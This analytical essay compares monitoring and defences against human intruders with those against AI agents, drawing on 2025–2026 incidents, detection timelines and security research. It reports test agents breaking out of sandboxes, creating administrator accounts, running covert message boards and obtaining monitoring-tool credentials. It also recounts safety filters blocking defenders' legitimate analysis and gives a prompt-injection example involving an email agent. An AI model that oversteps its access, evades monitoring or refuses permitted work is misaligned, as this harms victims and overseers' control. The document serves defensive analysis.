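These records can reveal a lot about an attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude mainly against governments and drone makers in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had attacked, studied or included in its plans. Investigators of an ordinary break-in usually start with the traces on one victim's machines, which reveal little about whom the intruder meant to attack next.

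A provider can also close accounts, while police have no similar way to switch off a suspect's laptop remotely. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking, or about 16 a week. It found them through automated safeguards and human investigators.

But closing an account doesn't undo harm already done. Before Anthropic cut it off, the Russian group had copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. The account may also belong to someone other than the attacker. In another case Anthropic describes, extortionists stole a company's key to its AI service and used it for about three weeks against other organisations, including a French retail chain. This activity may at first have looked to the provider like an honest customer's.

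AI systems are also easier to test than people. A developer can put the same model in the same situation thousands of times, change one detail and see what difference it makes, as OpenAI did when it repeated its July test with the instructions and software its customers get. An employer can't do this with a job applicant. References and criminal records describe past behavior, usually under different temptations.

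The break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed in the summer weaken this argument, because they happened during tests. A test is safe only if the model can't get out of the test environment, and informative only if the model behaves the same way with real customers. Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation, and a model could also behave well because it suspects a test.

Finally, a developer can change or stop every copy of a model it hosts, a control that nobody has over human hackers. OpenAI's response in July is an example. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI says that by 23 July it had shut down all known work involving the research model's family. It then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July. The nine-day response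 was quick by the standards of a criminal investigation but slow for a company trying to find every copy of its own software.

### The limits on watching people

The law protects people's computers from much of this scrutiny. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before searching someone's computer, and a judge should grant one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court applied the same rule to the phones of people under arrest. To listen in on communications as they happen, investigators must also explain why ordinary methods have failed or probably would fail.

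In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 normally requires a minister's decision and a judicial commissioner's approval before the authorities intercept someone's messages. The commissioners are current or former senior judges.

Even with a warrant, police may be unable to read an encrypted disk. British law makes it a crime to refuse a lawful order to hand over a password. American courts disagree about whether the right against self-incrimination allows such an order.

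In an ordinary criminal case, police need a reason to suspect someone before they search, but a provider can scan all its customers' activity to find suspects. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, and customers accept the provider's terms when they sign up.

Employers can see more than the police can, at least on their own machines. American federal law broadly allows employers to monitor staff who have consented, and New York State requires employers to tell new staff in writing if they monitor email or internet use. European rules are stricter. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights sided with an engineer whose employer had read his private messages. It said national courts should consider whether the employer warned the worker, how far the monitoring went, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. Under European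 data-protection law, monitoring should also be necessary and proportionate.

None of these rules protects an AI agent for its own sake. A company can record every command an agent gives, read its written reasoning and rerun the same task to see what happens. It couldn't do all of that with a human engineer who has the same passwords.

The people who use the agent do have rights, however. A provider that reads everything its model writes will also read its customers' medical questions, legal problems and business plans, so close monitoring of hosted models intrudes mostly on the privacy of honest customers. Data-protection law limits what the provider can do with this information. Providers have also sold some businesses contracts under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers, which leaves nothing to search if something goes wrong.

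### How five incidents came to light

If providers' monitoring works as well as its supporters hope, providers should notice attacks early, and often before anyone else does. The table gives the dates for five incidents. People directed the agents in the first and last, while in the other three, agents took unsanctioned actions during developers' own work.

| Incident | Began | Who noticed, and when | Stopped | Disclosed |
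|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | By mid-September 2025 | Anthropic, in mid-September | Anthropic closed accounts over the next ten days | 13 November 2025 |
| Break-ins by Anthropic's test agents | April 2026, for the earliest | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July, in a search of old records | Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July | Victims told from 27 July, public on 30 July |
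| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026, Australian time | OpenAI, by 12 August, in a search of old records | OpenAI found no sign of continuing access | Government told on 10 September, public in late September |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, on about 11 July. OpenAI made the link on 20 July | 13 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| 1,200 websites | 25 September 2026 | An outside researcher, from about 2 October | Still going in mid-October | 19 October |

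The espionage campaign is the best example in favour of monitoring. Anthropic noticed the misuse itself, then warned victims and cut off the spies within ten days. Its public account gives no start date for the campaign, so we can't tell how quickly the monitoring detected it.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, so it must have noticed the agents on about the day they got in, but it didn't know whose they were. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether any of OpenAI's data was affected.

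OpenAI discovered its role almost by accident. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its own research systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already changed two of those passwords during its own investigation. OpenAI says this match was one of the clues that both companies were investigating the same attack.

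OpenAI found the Medicare case through a search of old records that it began because of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic began its search for the same reason. Without Hugging Face's announcement, either company might have taken much longer to look.

OpenAI's email about Medicare also shows how delays can occur after a warning arrives. It reached Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, but staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. According to Information Age, the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of the break-in nine days after the email.

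The operator who attacked 1,200 websites probably left records with at least one provider. If he bought the tokens his agents used, some company processed his requests for three weeks. But the researcher Snorre Fagerland found the operation from outside, by scanning the web for exposed control panels.

Satter reports in *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* that a scan by one person found about two dozen cases of people using the program Cairn maliciously. One attacker stole a large collection of credit card data, and another tried to make agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange. It is unclear how many of these cases the providers had already noticed, but the fact that one person could find this many suggests that their monitoring misses a good deal.

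### Compared with human intruders

Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, investigates computer break-ins for its clients and measures how long each intruder was inside before anyone noticed. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days in cases of espionage and of North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false identities.

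For the four incidents with a known start date, the time from start to discovery falls on both sides of the 14-day median:

- Hugging Face noticed the July attack within about a day, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents after nine days.
- Fagerland found the attacker of 1,200 websites after a week at the earliest.
- OpenAI took up to 54 days to identify the Medicare break-in, and Services Australia learned of it after 84.
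- Anthropic took between 12 and 16 weeks to find the earliest of its agents' break-ins.

When the developer had to find the problem in its own records, it generally took longer than the median victim takes to detect a human intruder, but less time than the median for detecting spies. This is a poor result, given that the records covered every step the systems took.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the developers. Mandiant's clients are organisations that discovered a break-in and could pay for help, so the median excludes intrusions that nobody notices. Many criminals also want the victim to notice, because they are demanding a ransom. The Medicare agent, by contrast, seems to have been active for about an hour before dawn, which would leave the victim's staff much less to find.

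It may be better to compare how often victims detect intruders themselves. Kutscher reports that organisations found the first evidence of an intruder themselves in 52 per cent of cases in 2025, up from 43 per cent in 2024. Among four victims of stray AI agents, Hugging Face found the first evidence itself in July, but Services Australia and the first two of Anthropic's victims that the company managed to reach did not. Four organisations are far too few for a rate, but they give no reason to think that victims notice AI agents more easily than they notice people.

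The developers did have one clear advantage in that the evidence still existed. Some spies install software called BRICKSTORM on equipment such as routers, where it has gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so when they discover such an intruder, they can't tell how he got in or the full extent of what he did. OpenAI, by contrast, is checking its agents' work as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). It found the Medicare break-in among what it called billions of runs.

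Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on such a search, using around 7,000 processors to have its models examine about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. OpenAI expects the review to take months, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Three months at that rate would cost about $45 million. Few victims of a human intruder could afford such an investigation, but most would not need one because they would have only a handful of intruders to trace.

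### Why records didn't become warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected an agent probing the research network. Staff traced this to the hacking test and learned that agents were exchanging messages, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the shared server, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and restarted the tests two days later. The next day, agents built a new message board.

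Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports these earlier alerts. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its importance at the time. The monitoring tools worked, but people did not recognize what the alerts meant, which is also how many companies miss human intruders.

False alarms help explain why staff let alerts pass. Anthropic found six runs with break-ins among the 141,006 it reviewed. If an automated filter had caught all six and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the others (an invented rate), investigators would have had 1,416 runs to examine, and only one in 236 would have contained a break-in. Someone who has opened 200 false alarms in a row is likely to look less carefully at the next one.

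Providers also face some problems that better filters would only partly solve. Hosted models produce far more activity than people could read, so providers must leave most of the monitoring to other software. Harmful hacking often looks the same as authorized security work, so a provider can't judge every request by its content alone. Models don't always write down the reasoning behind their actions in a form people can follow, and future models may do so less.

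Overly restrictive safeguards can also hinder defenders. While Hugging Face was under attack, its security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the analysis, according to The Record. The team used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

A capable agent may be able to interfere with its monitoring. Axios reports that in July, OpenAI's agents gained access to 956 stored secrets in the company's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A human intruder would want the same credentials, but a developer's agents start out inside the developer's network, with computing power and software it has given them.

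### The least-watched agents were the developers' own

A provider's public products are probably the best-monitored AI systems. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts are accurate, both companies monitored paying customers more closely than their own most capable agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its public products. OpenAI says those safeguards would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Anthropic had also left its usual monitoring off.

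That arrangement makes some sense if the main danger is a criminal with an account, but much less for unsanctioned actions by an AI, which can happen without a criminal and are most likely when a strong model has a hard task and few restrictions.

At the Australian hearing in October, Jason Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. The Medicare warning had taken 83 days, but KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his claim that the monitoring allowed OpenAI to tell the government of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours.

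This is a large improvement, though the only evidence is one case and the company's own account of it. The improvement also depends on a rule that suits tests better than ordinary work. In a sealed test, any contact with the outside internet is suspicious, so the alarm can be simple. An agent that books holidays contacts outside websites all day, so a monitor has to work out which visits the customer would have allowed.

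A developer that watches its own agents also has a conflict of interest. Banning a criminal protects its business and gives it a success to report, but if it finds that its own agent broke into a government portal, it can expect to make public apologies and perhaps face a lawsuit. OpenAI had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August and waited 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. That may be true, but the victim of a break-in would rather not let the company responsible for the agent decide when to disclose it.

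Outside investigators can help only as far as the company lets them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period included the attack on Hugging Face but not the alerts of 27 June and 5 July or the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July.

### Open-weight models on private machines

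All these powers depend on a provider between the user and the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home has no account to close and sends no prompts to a company that could log them. The developer can test the model before release and improve the next version, but it can't change the copies that people already have.

Watching such a model means watching the person who runs it. Police need a reason to suspect the owner and usually a warrant to search the machine, which may be encrypted. Until then, the victims' own defences are most likely to detect an attack.

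Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, has already installed models on its own machines, where no outsider could read its prompts, according to Il Foglio. In September, researchers at the company Genians found traces of an open-source programming agent in PDF files that the group had used to hide malicious software. Investigators have always studied Kimsuky this way, by examining what it sends to its victims. Vapor Panda, the group that attacked more than 200 organisations in October, may also have run models on its own machines.

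The number of known cases is a poor measure of how often attackers run AI agents on their own computers. An attacker who uses a hosted model can show up in the provider's records and published reports, as well as in the victim's logs. If the attacker runs everything at home, only the victim's logs can show the attack, and the victim may never learn that an AI agent was involved.

Open-source software is different from an open-weight model, though attackers often use both. In early July, agents carried out 12 waves of attacks on Taiwanese government systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel files. Il Foglio reports that the attackers used open-source tools, including OpenClaw, the agent software that emptied Summer Yue's inbox. Such software can send its requests to a hosted model, whose provider still sees them, or to a model on the same machine.

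Hardware offers some control over the largest models. A model needs enough memory to hold its parameters, the adjustable values that make it up. A trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, take about 500 gigabytes. An ordinary laptop has perhaps 16 or 32 gigabytes, and Nvidia's H100 chip has 80, so the model would need at least seven H100s. A state or a rich gang can buy those chips, but most others would have to rent them. The rental company would then know who was paying and could cut off the machine, though it wouldn't normally read what the model was doing.

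Smaller open-weight models run on much cheaper equipment but are weaker, so the danger they pose depends on how capable a model has to be for a particular crime.

### How far behind are they?

The summer results from AISI and CAISI roughly show the gap between open-weight and closed models in hacking. On the simulated company network, the open-weight Kimi K3 finished one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models finished six and seven out of ten.

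In April, the second-best model, which was closed, averaged 16 of the 32 steps. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, averaged 17 in results published three months later. By this measure, it was only about three months behind the second-best closed model, though it still trailed the best. The estimate is crude because it comes from one test with few attempts, and a model's release and its test results can be some time apart. The closed models have also improved since then, and solved AISI's harder network in December.

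If the gap stays at a few months, providers can watch almost everyone who uses a new hacking ability, but only for those months. After that, careful attackers can use the same ability in private. In the meantime, companies can use the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses before everyone has models that strong. But a company that takes a year to install a repair benefits little from a three-month head start.

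Monitoring also continues to catch attackers after the gap has closed, because many of them prefer hosted models. According to kv.by, all four campaigns CrowdStrike recorded between May and August used commercial models. Each attacker could have used at least one somewhat capable open-weight model for free, but a hosted model is usually stronger and needs no expensive machine. The attackers had also got past the hosted models' safeguards, so they may have seen little reason to switch. If providers get better at detecting misuse, more attackers will presumably accept a weaker model in exchange for privacy.

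Agent software tends to keep detailed records wherever it runs, because the agents need them to continue their work. In 2026, several attackers left such records where researchers could read them. A person who directs agents also has to write down much of the plan, some of which a person breaking into a network by hand would keep in their head. Police who seize the machine and can decrypt it may therefore find a more complete account of the crime than a hacker working without agents would have left.

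Open-weight agents that act unasked are a different problem, because the operator usually isn't trying to hide anything but may not be watching. A provider that noticed a strange pattern across thousands of customers could warn all of them or withdraw the model, but nobody can see such a pattern among thousands of private machines. Each owner has to notice the trouble alone and know how to stop it. Even Yue, a specialist, had to run to her computer to stop her agent. A report by the company Kiteworks, cited by Il Foglio, found that 60 per cent of organisations don't know how to quickly stop an agent that is making mistakes.

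## Do the same defences protect against both?

On 21 September 2026, an AI agent broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a mostly volunteer organisation that looks for security flaws and warns the people who can fix them. Ten days later, nobody knew whether the agent was part of a larger attack or had come from a test of hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026). DIVD had to stop the agent either way. Victims often can't tell who or what is attacking them, so it helps if their defences work without that knowledge.

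### Four basic defences

A patch is an update that fixes a flaw in software. Once users install it, it protects equally well against people and agents. No patch exists yet for a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has a fix. The DIVD agent used two zero-days in Zammad, a helpdesk program. One let it run commands on the server without logging in, and the other gave it full control of the machine. The first flaw can't be exploited on Zammad version 7, so a server running that version would apparently have been safe from this way in even before anyone reported the flaw.

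With strong login checks, a stolen password isn't enough to get in. The best checks use a secret key that stays on the owner's device and works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't steal it. An agent can't guess such a key any better than a person can. These checks matter because intruders are now "logging in rather than hacking in", as Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike put it in Infosecurity Magazine's *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy*.

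Login checks have gaps that agents are good at finding. The DIVD attackers took over the sessions of users who had already logged in. Programs also need passwords to connect to each other, usually without a second check. In the ten-hour break-in that Unit 42 investigated, agents searched the victim's code for passwords left by programmers, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*.

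Least privilege and a divided network limit the damage an intruder can do. Under least privilege, a helpdesk program can read tickets but not the payroll. If the network allows traffic between its parts only where the work requires it, an intruder who controls the helpdesk server has no direct route to the payroll server. At DIVD, the agent gained full control of the server within seconds and copied data from other services. DIVD says its divided network and its staff's response kept the attackers from getting further.

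All four measures restrict what a user or program can do, whatever its motive, but they work against people partly because people get tired or give up. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that, at one of the Argentine health organisations, an agent switched to another method 29 seconds after a defence blocked its first attempt. Within another 17 minutes, it had five scrambled passwords from the server that controls the network's accounts.

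Suppose that each new method has a 5 per cent chance of working. A person who gives up after five tries gets in about 23 per cent of the time, while an agent that makes 50 tries gets in about 92 per cent of the time. The result is very different if failed attempts can get the intruder shut out. If each attempt has a chance *s* of working and a chance *b* of triggering a block that ends the attack, then even with unlimited tries,

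**chance of getting in = s ÷ (s + b)**

With *s* at 5 per cent and *b* at 10 per cent, the agent succeeds only a third of the time, however fast or persistent it is. These figures are invented, and a real intruder may come back through another account. The block also has to be automatic, because if a person must read an alert first, *b* is effectively zero until they do.

### The case for doing the basics properly

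Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse of AI should be outside the model. A model can't determine from a request for a persuasive email whether the sender wants to market a product or steal passwords. Email filters, browser warnings and secure operating systems can stop the theft regardless of who wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor think these defences need strengthening against AI, but they consider the approach developed against human attackers sound. They would also apply least privilege to AI systems, giving them only the access they need, as organisations already do with staff.

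Bruce Schneier also focuses on defending the target, but he is less confident about the outcome. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, on the blog Schneier on Security, he discusses a 2026 statement by the security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which warned that AI models could hack into networks autonomously. He notes that specialists have recommended all of the statement's advice for years, if not decades, and that the agencies themselves called it more urgent but not new.

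Schneier sees little alternative to protecting the targets, since people can turn to open-weight models, which commercial providers' safeguards and monitoring don't cover. Developers also can't remove the dangerous knowledge, since a model needs the same knowledge to find and repair flaws as to exploit them. He expects any solution to involve using AI for defence, and doesn't claim that the old measures are enough.

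Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that the same measures can stop both kinds of attacker. The difficulty is getting organisations to apply them. Schneier says witnesses discussed the same measures at a hearing in Congress in 1998, and many organisations still haven't applied them 28 years later. Anyone who argues that these measures would be enough if applied needs to explain why organisations would apply them now.

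### How quickly defenders respond

DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to prepare its first response and another 9 hours to contain the attack, according to iXBT. The public case list of DIVD CSIRT, the institute's incident team, shows that the team opened a case on 22 September but doesn't include response times, so the figures are second-hand.

If they are right, detection took only about 1 per cent of the 28 hours and 19 minutes. Instant detection would have saved 19 minutes, while preparing the first response in one hour would have saved 18 hours. The agent was also easier to detect and investigate than it might have been. DIVD called the attack "loud and very very messy", and said the agent had disrupted one of its own methods by trying large numbers of passwords. Its detailed code comments also helped the investigators.

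A careful person could also have done a lot in 28 hours. In 2025, criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine. CrowdStrike's old target for defenders was to detect an intruder in one minute, investigate in ten and finish responding within an hour. DIVD's response was too slow for either kind of attacker, though it was dealing with unknown flaws and relied mostly on volunteers.

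Delays in patching are much longer. Verizon, the American telecommunications company, reported in 2026 that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting, up from 32 days the year before. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* calls the same figures means, but "median" is probably correct, because Tenable, which supplied some of the data, uses that term in its *Vulnerability Watch*. Exploited flaws were also the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31 per cent of breaches.

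The Center for Internet Security reports that the median organisation also faced roughly 50 per cent more critical flaws than the year before. The number of flaws open at any one time equals the number arriving each day multiplied by the average number of days each stays open. If that average rose in line with the median, a typical organisation now has about twice as many critical flaws open as a year earlier (1.5 × 43/32 ≈ 2.0).

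When flaws stay open for 43 days, the number that attackers can reach in that time matters much more than whether each attack takes 20 minutes or 20 hours. The man who sent agents against more than 1,200 websites needed about three weeks, so slow patching is now risky even for a small company.

Attackers also try to exploit flaws sooner after they are disclosed. iXBT cites research in which the average time to the first attempt fell from 115 days in 2024 to 44 in 2025. It can be far shorter for the flaws most attractive to attackers. Matthijs van Amelsfort, director of the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, told Security Delta that attackers used to need days and now need hours.

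Organisations don't have to fix every flaw at that speed. Attackers exploited less than 1 per cent of software flaws in 2025, according to a report by the company VulnCheck cited in TechTarget's *News brief*. In June, the American agency CISA gave federal bodies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, including some that attackers can exploit automatically. Meeting that deadline would cut the 43 days to three for those flaws, but CISA can't impose it on private companies.

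### An agent with its own login

The four defences are mostly designed to stop an attacker who starts outside, but a workplace AI agent already has a login, as an employee does. Help Net Security reports that researchers at Transluce, an AI research laboratory, found agents probing for security flaws during ordinary data retrieval, without being told to.

Organisations have long run programmes against disloyal employees. Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (2022) recommends vetting new hires, watching for suspicious or disruptive behaviour, splitting sensitive tasks between people, limiting access and closing accounts when someone leaves.

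Guidance for agents is less developed. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards body, published a concept paper called *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST proposes adapting existing standards for logins and permissions, and asks for comments on basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, how an agent can prove that it is acting for a particular person, and how to apply least privilege when no one can fully predict what the agent will need to do.

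| Measure | With an employee | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | References and criminal records | Tests before use, which may not resemble the real work |
| Limited access | Follows from the job description | Works, but the agent's needs change from task to task |
| Two people for a sensitive task | The second person may refuse or report it | Works with a person, much less well with a copy of the same agent |
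| Watching for warning signs | Resentment, money troubles, odd working hours | Only unusual activity, since an agent has no debts and may work all night |
| Closing the account | Usually on the day the person leaves | Can take seconds if the agent has an account of its own |
| Discipline and prosecution | Deter many people | Can deter only the people responsible for the agent |

Of the defences used against people, access controls carry over best to AI agents, provided that each agent has its own identity. Many agents use a person's login or share a key with other programs, so a company that cancels the login or key to stop one agent may also cut off staff or other systems. In a survey of 89 organisations cited by iXBT, those that gave each agent its own identity were almost twice as likely to say they could withdraw its access within minutes. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported,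 but the result makes sense because a company can cancel a separate identity without cutting off other users.

Separate identities also make the records more useful. CrowdStrike (2026) warned that tools based on rules and logs can't distinguish a rogue agent from the person running it, and that a manipulated agent, or one that drifts from its purpose, may never break a rule. The company was announcing a product that would learn the normal behaviour of each agent and its owner and flag any departure. The approach is reasonable, but CrowdStrike published no results with the announcement, and an agent whose work varies a lot will have a very broad range of normal behaviour.

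An outsider can use prompt injection to make an agent do harm without breaking an access rule. Suppose a dental practice has an agent answer patients' emails using the receptionist's login. A stranger emails to ask for a file of patient records. The receptionist would probably refuse, but the agent might send it. The login permits both reading records and sending email, so no access rule would stop either step.

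The programmer Simon Willison says an agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft. The dental practice could give the agent an account that sees free appointments but no patient records. A malicious email could then, at worst, disrupt the appointment diary.

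This makes the agent less useful, since it could answer more questions if it could see the records. The practice could instead have the receptionist approve each use of a record, but with hundreds of requests a day she would soon be approving them without reading them. Approval works better for a few serious steps, such as sending a file to a new address.

### AI on the defending side

If people are too slow, defenders can use AI for some of the work. Stellar Cyber, which sells such software, tried it with customers over 124 days and evaluated 138,475 alerts. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) reports that the software closed 8,047 alerts as false alarms and passed 1,875 on as real threats. It saved each analyst 19 minutes an hour. An hour's work therefore took 41 minutes, so an analyst could do nearly 50% more in the same time.

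People and the software reached the same verdict 99.7 per cent of the time. But the 8,047 false alarms made up 64 per cent of the software's verdicts, which implies about 12,600 verdicts, or one for every 11 alerts evaluated. It is unclear what happened to the other alerts. If the agreement rate covered all the verdicts, there were about 38 disagreements, and the loss from one missed break-in can exceed the savings from correctly closing thousands of false alarms. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, especially if analysts saw the software's answer before giving their own.

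Faster sorting of alerts would have helped DIVD very little, since it lost most of its time after that step. AI could save more time by also containing the attack, for example by disconnecting a server. But it might disconnect a hospital's records system over a false alarm, and software with that power is one more agent that could do more than it was authorised to do. Lisa Liu of Stellar Cyber expects people to keep reviewing the software's decisions for the foreseeable future, because a single mistake could grow into a disaster.

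A sensible compromise is to let software act alone when the step is easy to undo, such as suspending an account for an hour, and to require a person's approval for anything more drastic. Organisations would have to decide which steps the software can take alone before an attack happens. Otherwise, if an attack comes at night, the response will be delayed until someone is awake to approve it.

AI can also repair flaws before anyone attacks. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws, and the average cost was about $152 per task. These results are much better evidence than a count of alerts, because the organisers knew where the planted flaws were. But each organisation that uses the affected software would still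 have to install the patch.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in many cases, because defenders can search their own systems and repair flaws before attackers find them. Defenders usually have the source code, and one repair can protect every user of a program. Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam told Infosecurity Magazine that defenders also know what normal activity in their business looks like, while attackers may not.

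The longer record gives some support to this optimism. TechTarget notes that the median time an intruder went unnoticed fell from 416 days about 15 years ago to 11 days in 2024, then rose to 14 days in 2025. Ransom demands account for some of the fall, but defenders still improved greatly while attackers were getting faster.

Attackers need only one way in, and they don't mind if their tools crash the victim's machines, whereas a company that installs a patch has to check that its own systems will still work. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. AI makes this comparison faster, so customers who install patches slowly may be in more danger after a patch is released than before.

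More discoveries can also overwhelm the people who have to deal with them. The Center for Internet Security says some programmes that accept reports have closed because they received too many, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Attackers also get poor output from AI. VulnCheck counted 16.5 per cent more exploits in 2025 than in 2024, partly because of AI-generated examples of attack code, but much of that code didn't work, and defenders still had to spend time finding out which examples did.

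The balance will probably differ between organisations. A company that updates all its customers' software automatically can benefit from AI within days of finding a flaw. A small firm that installs updates by hand every few months will be exposed to the faster attackers for most of that time. Old equipment is more exposed still, because its maker may have stopped issuing patches. Dimitri van Zantvliet, who chairs a Dutch association of security chiefs, told Security Delta that people are now discovering flaws in systems that may be 20 years old. A hospital that can't patch or replace such a machine can put it in a separate part of the network, where neither a person nor an agent can reach it from the reception computer.
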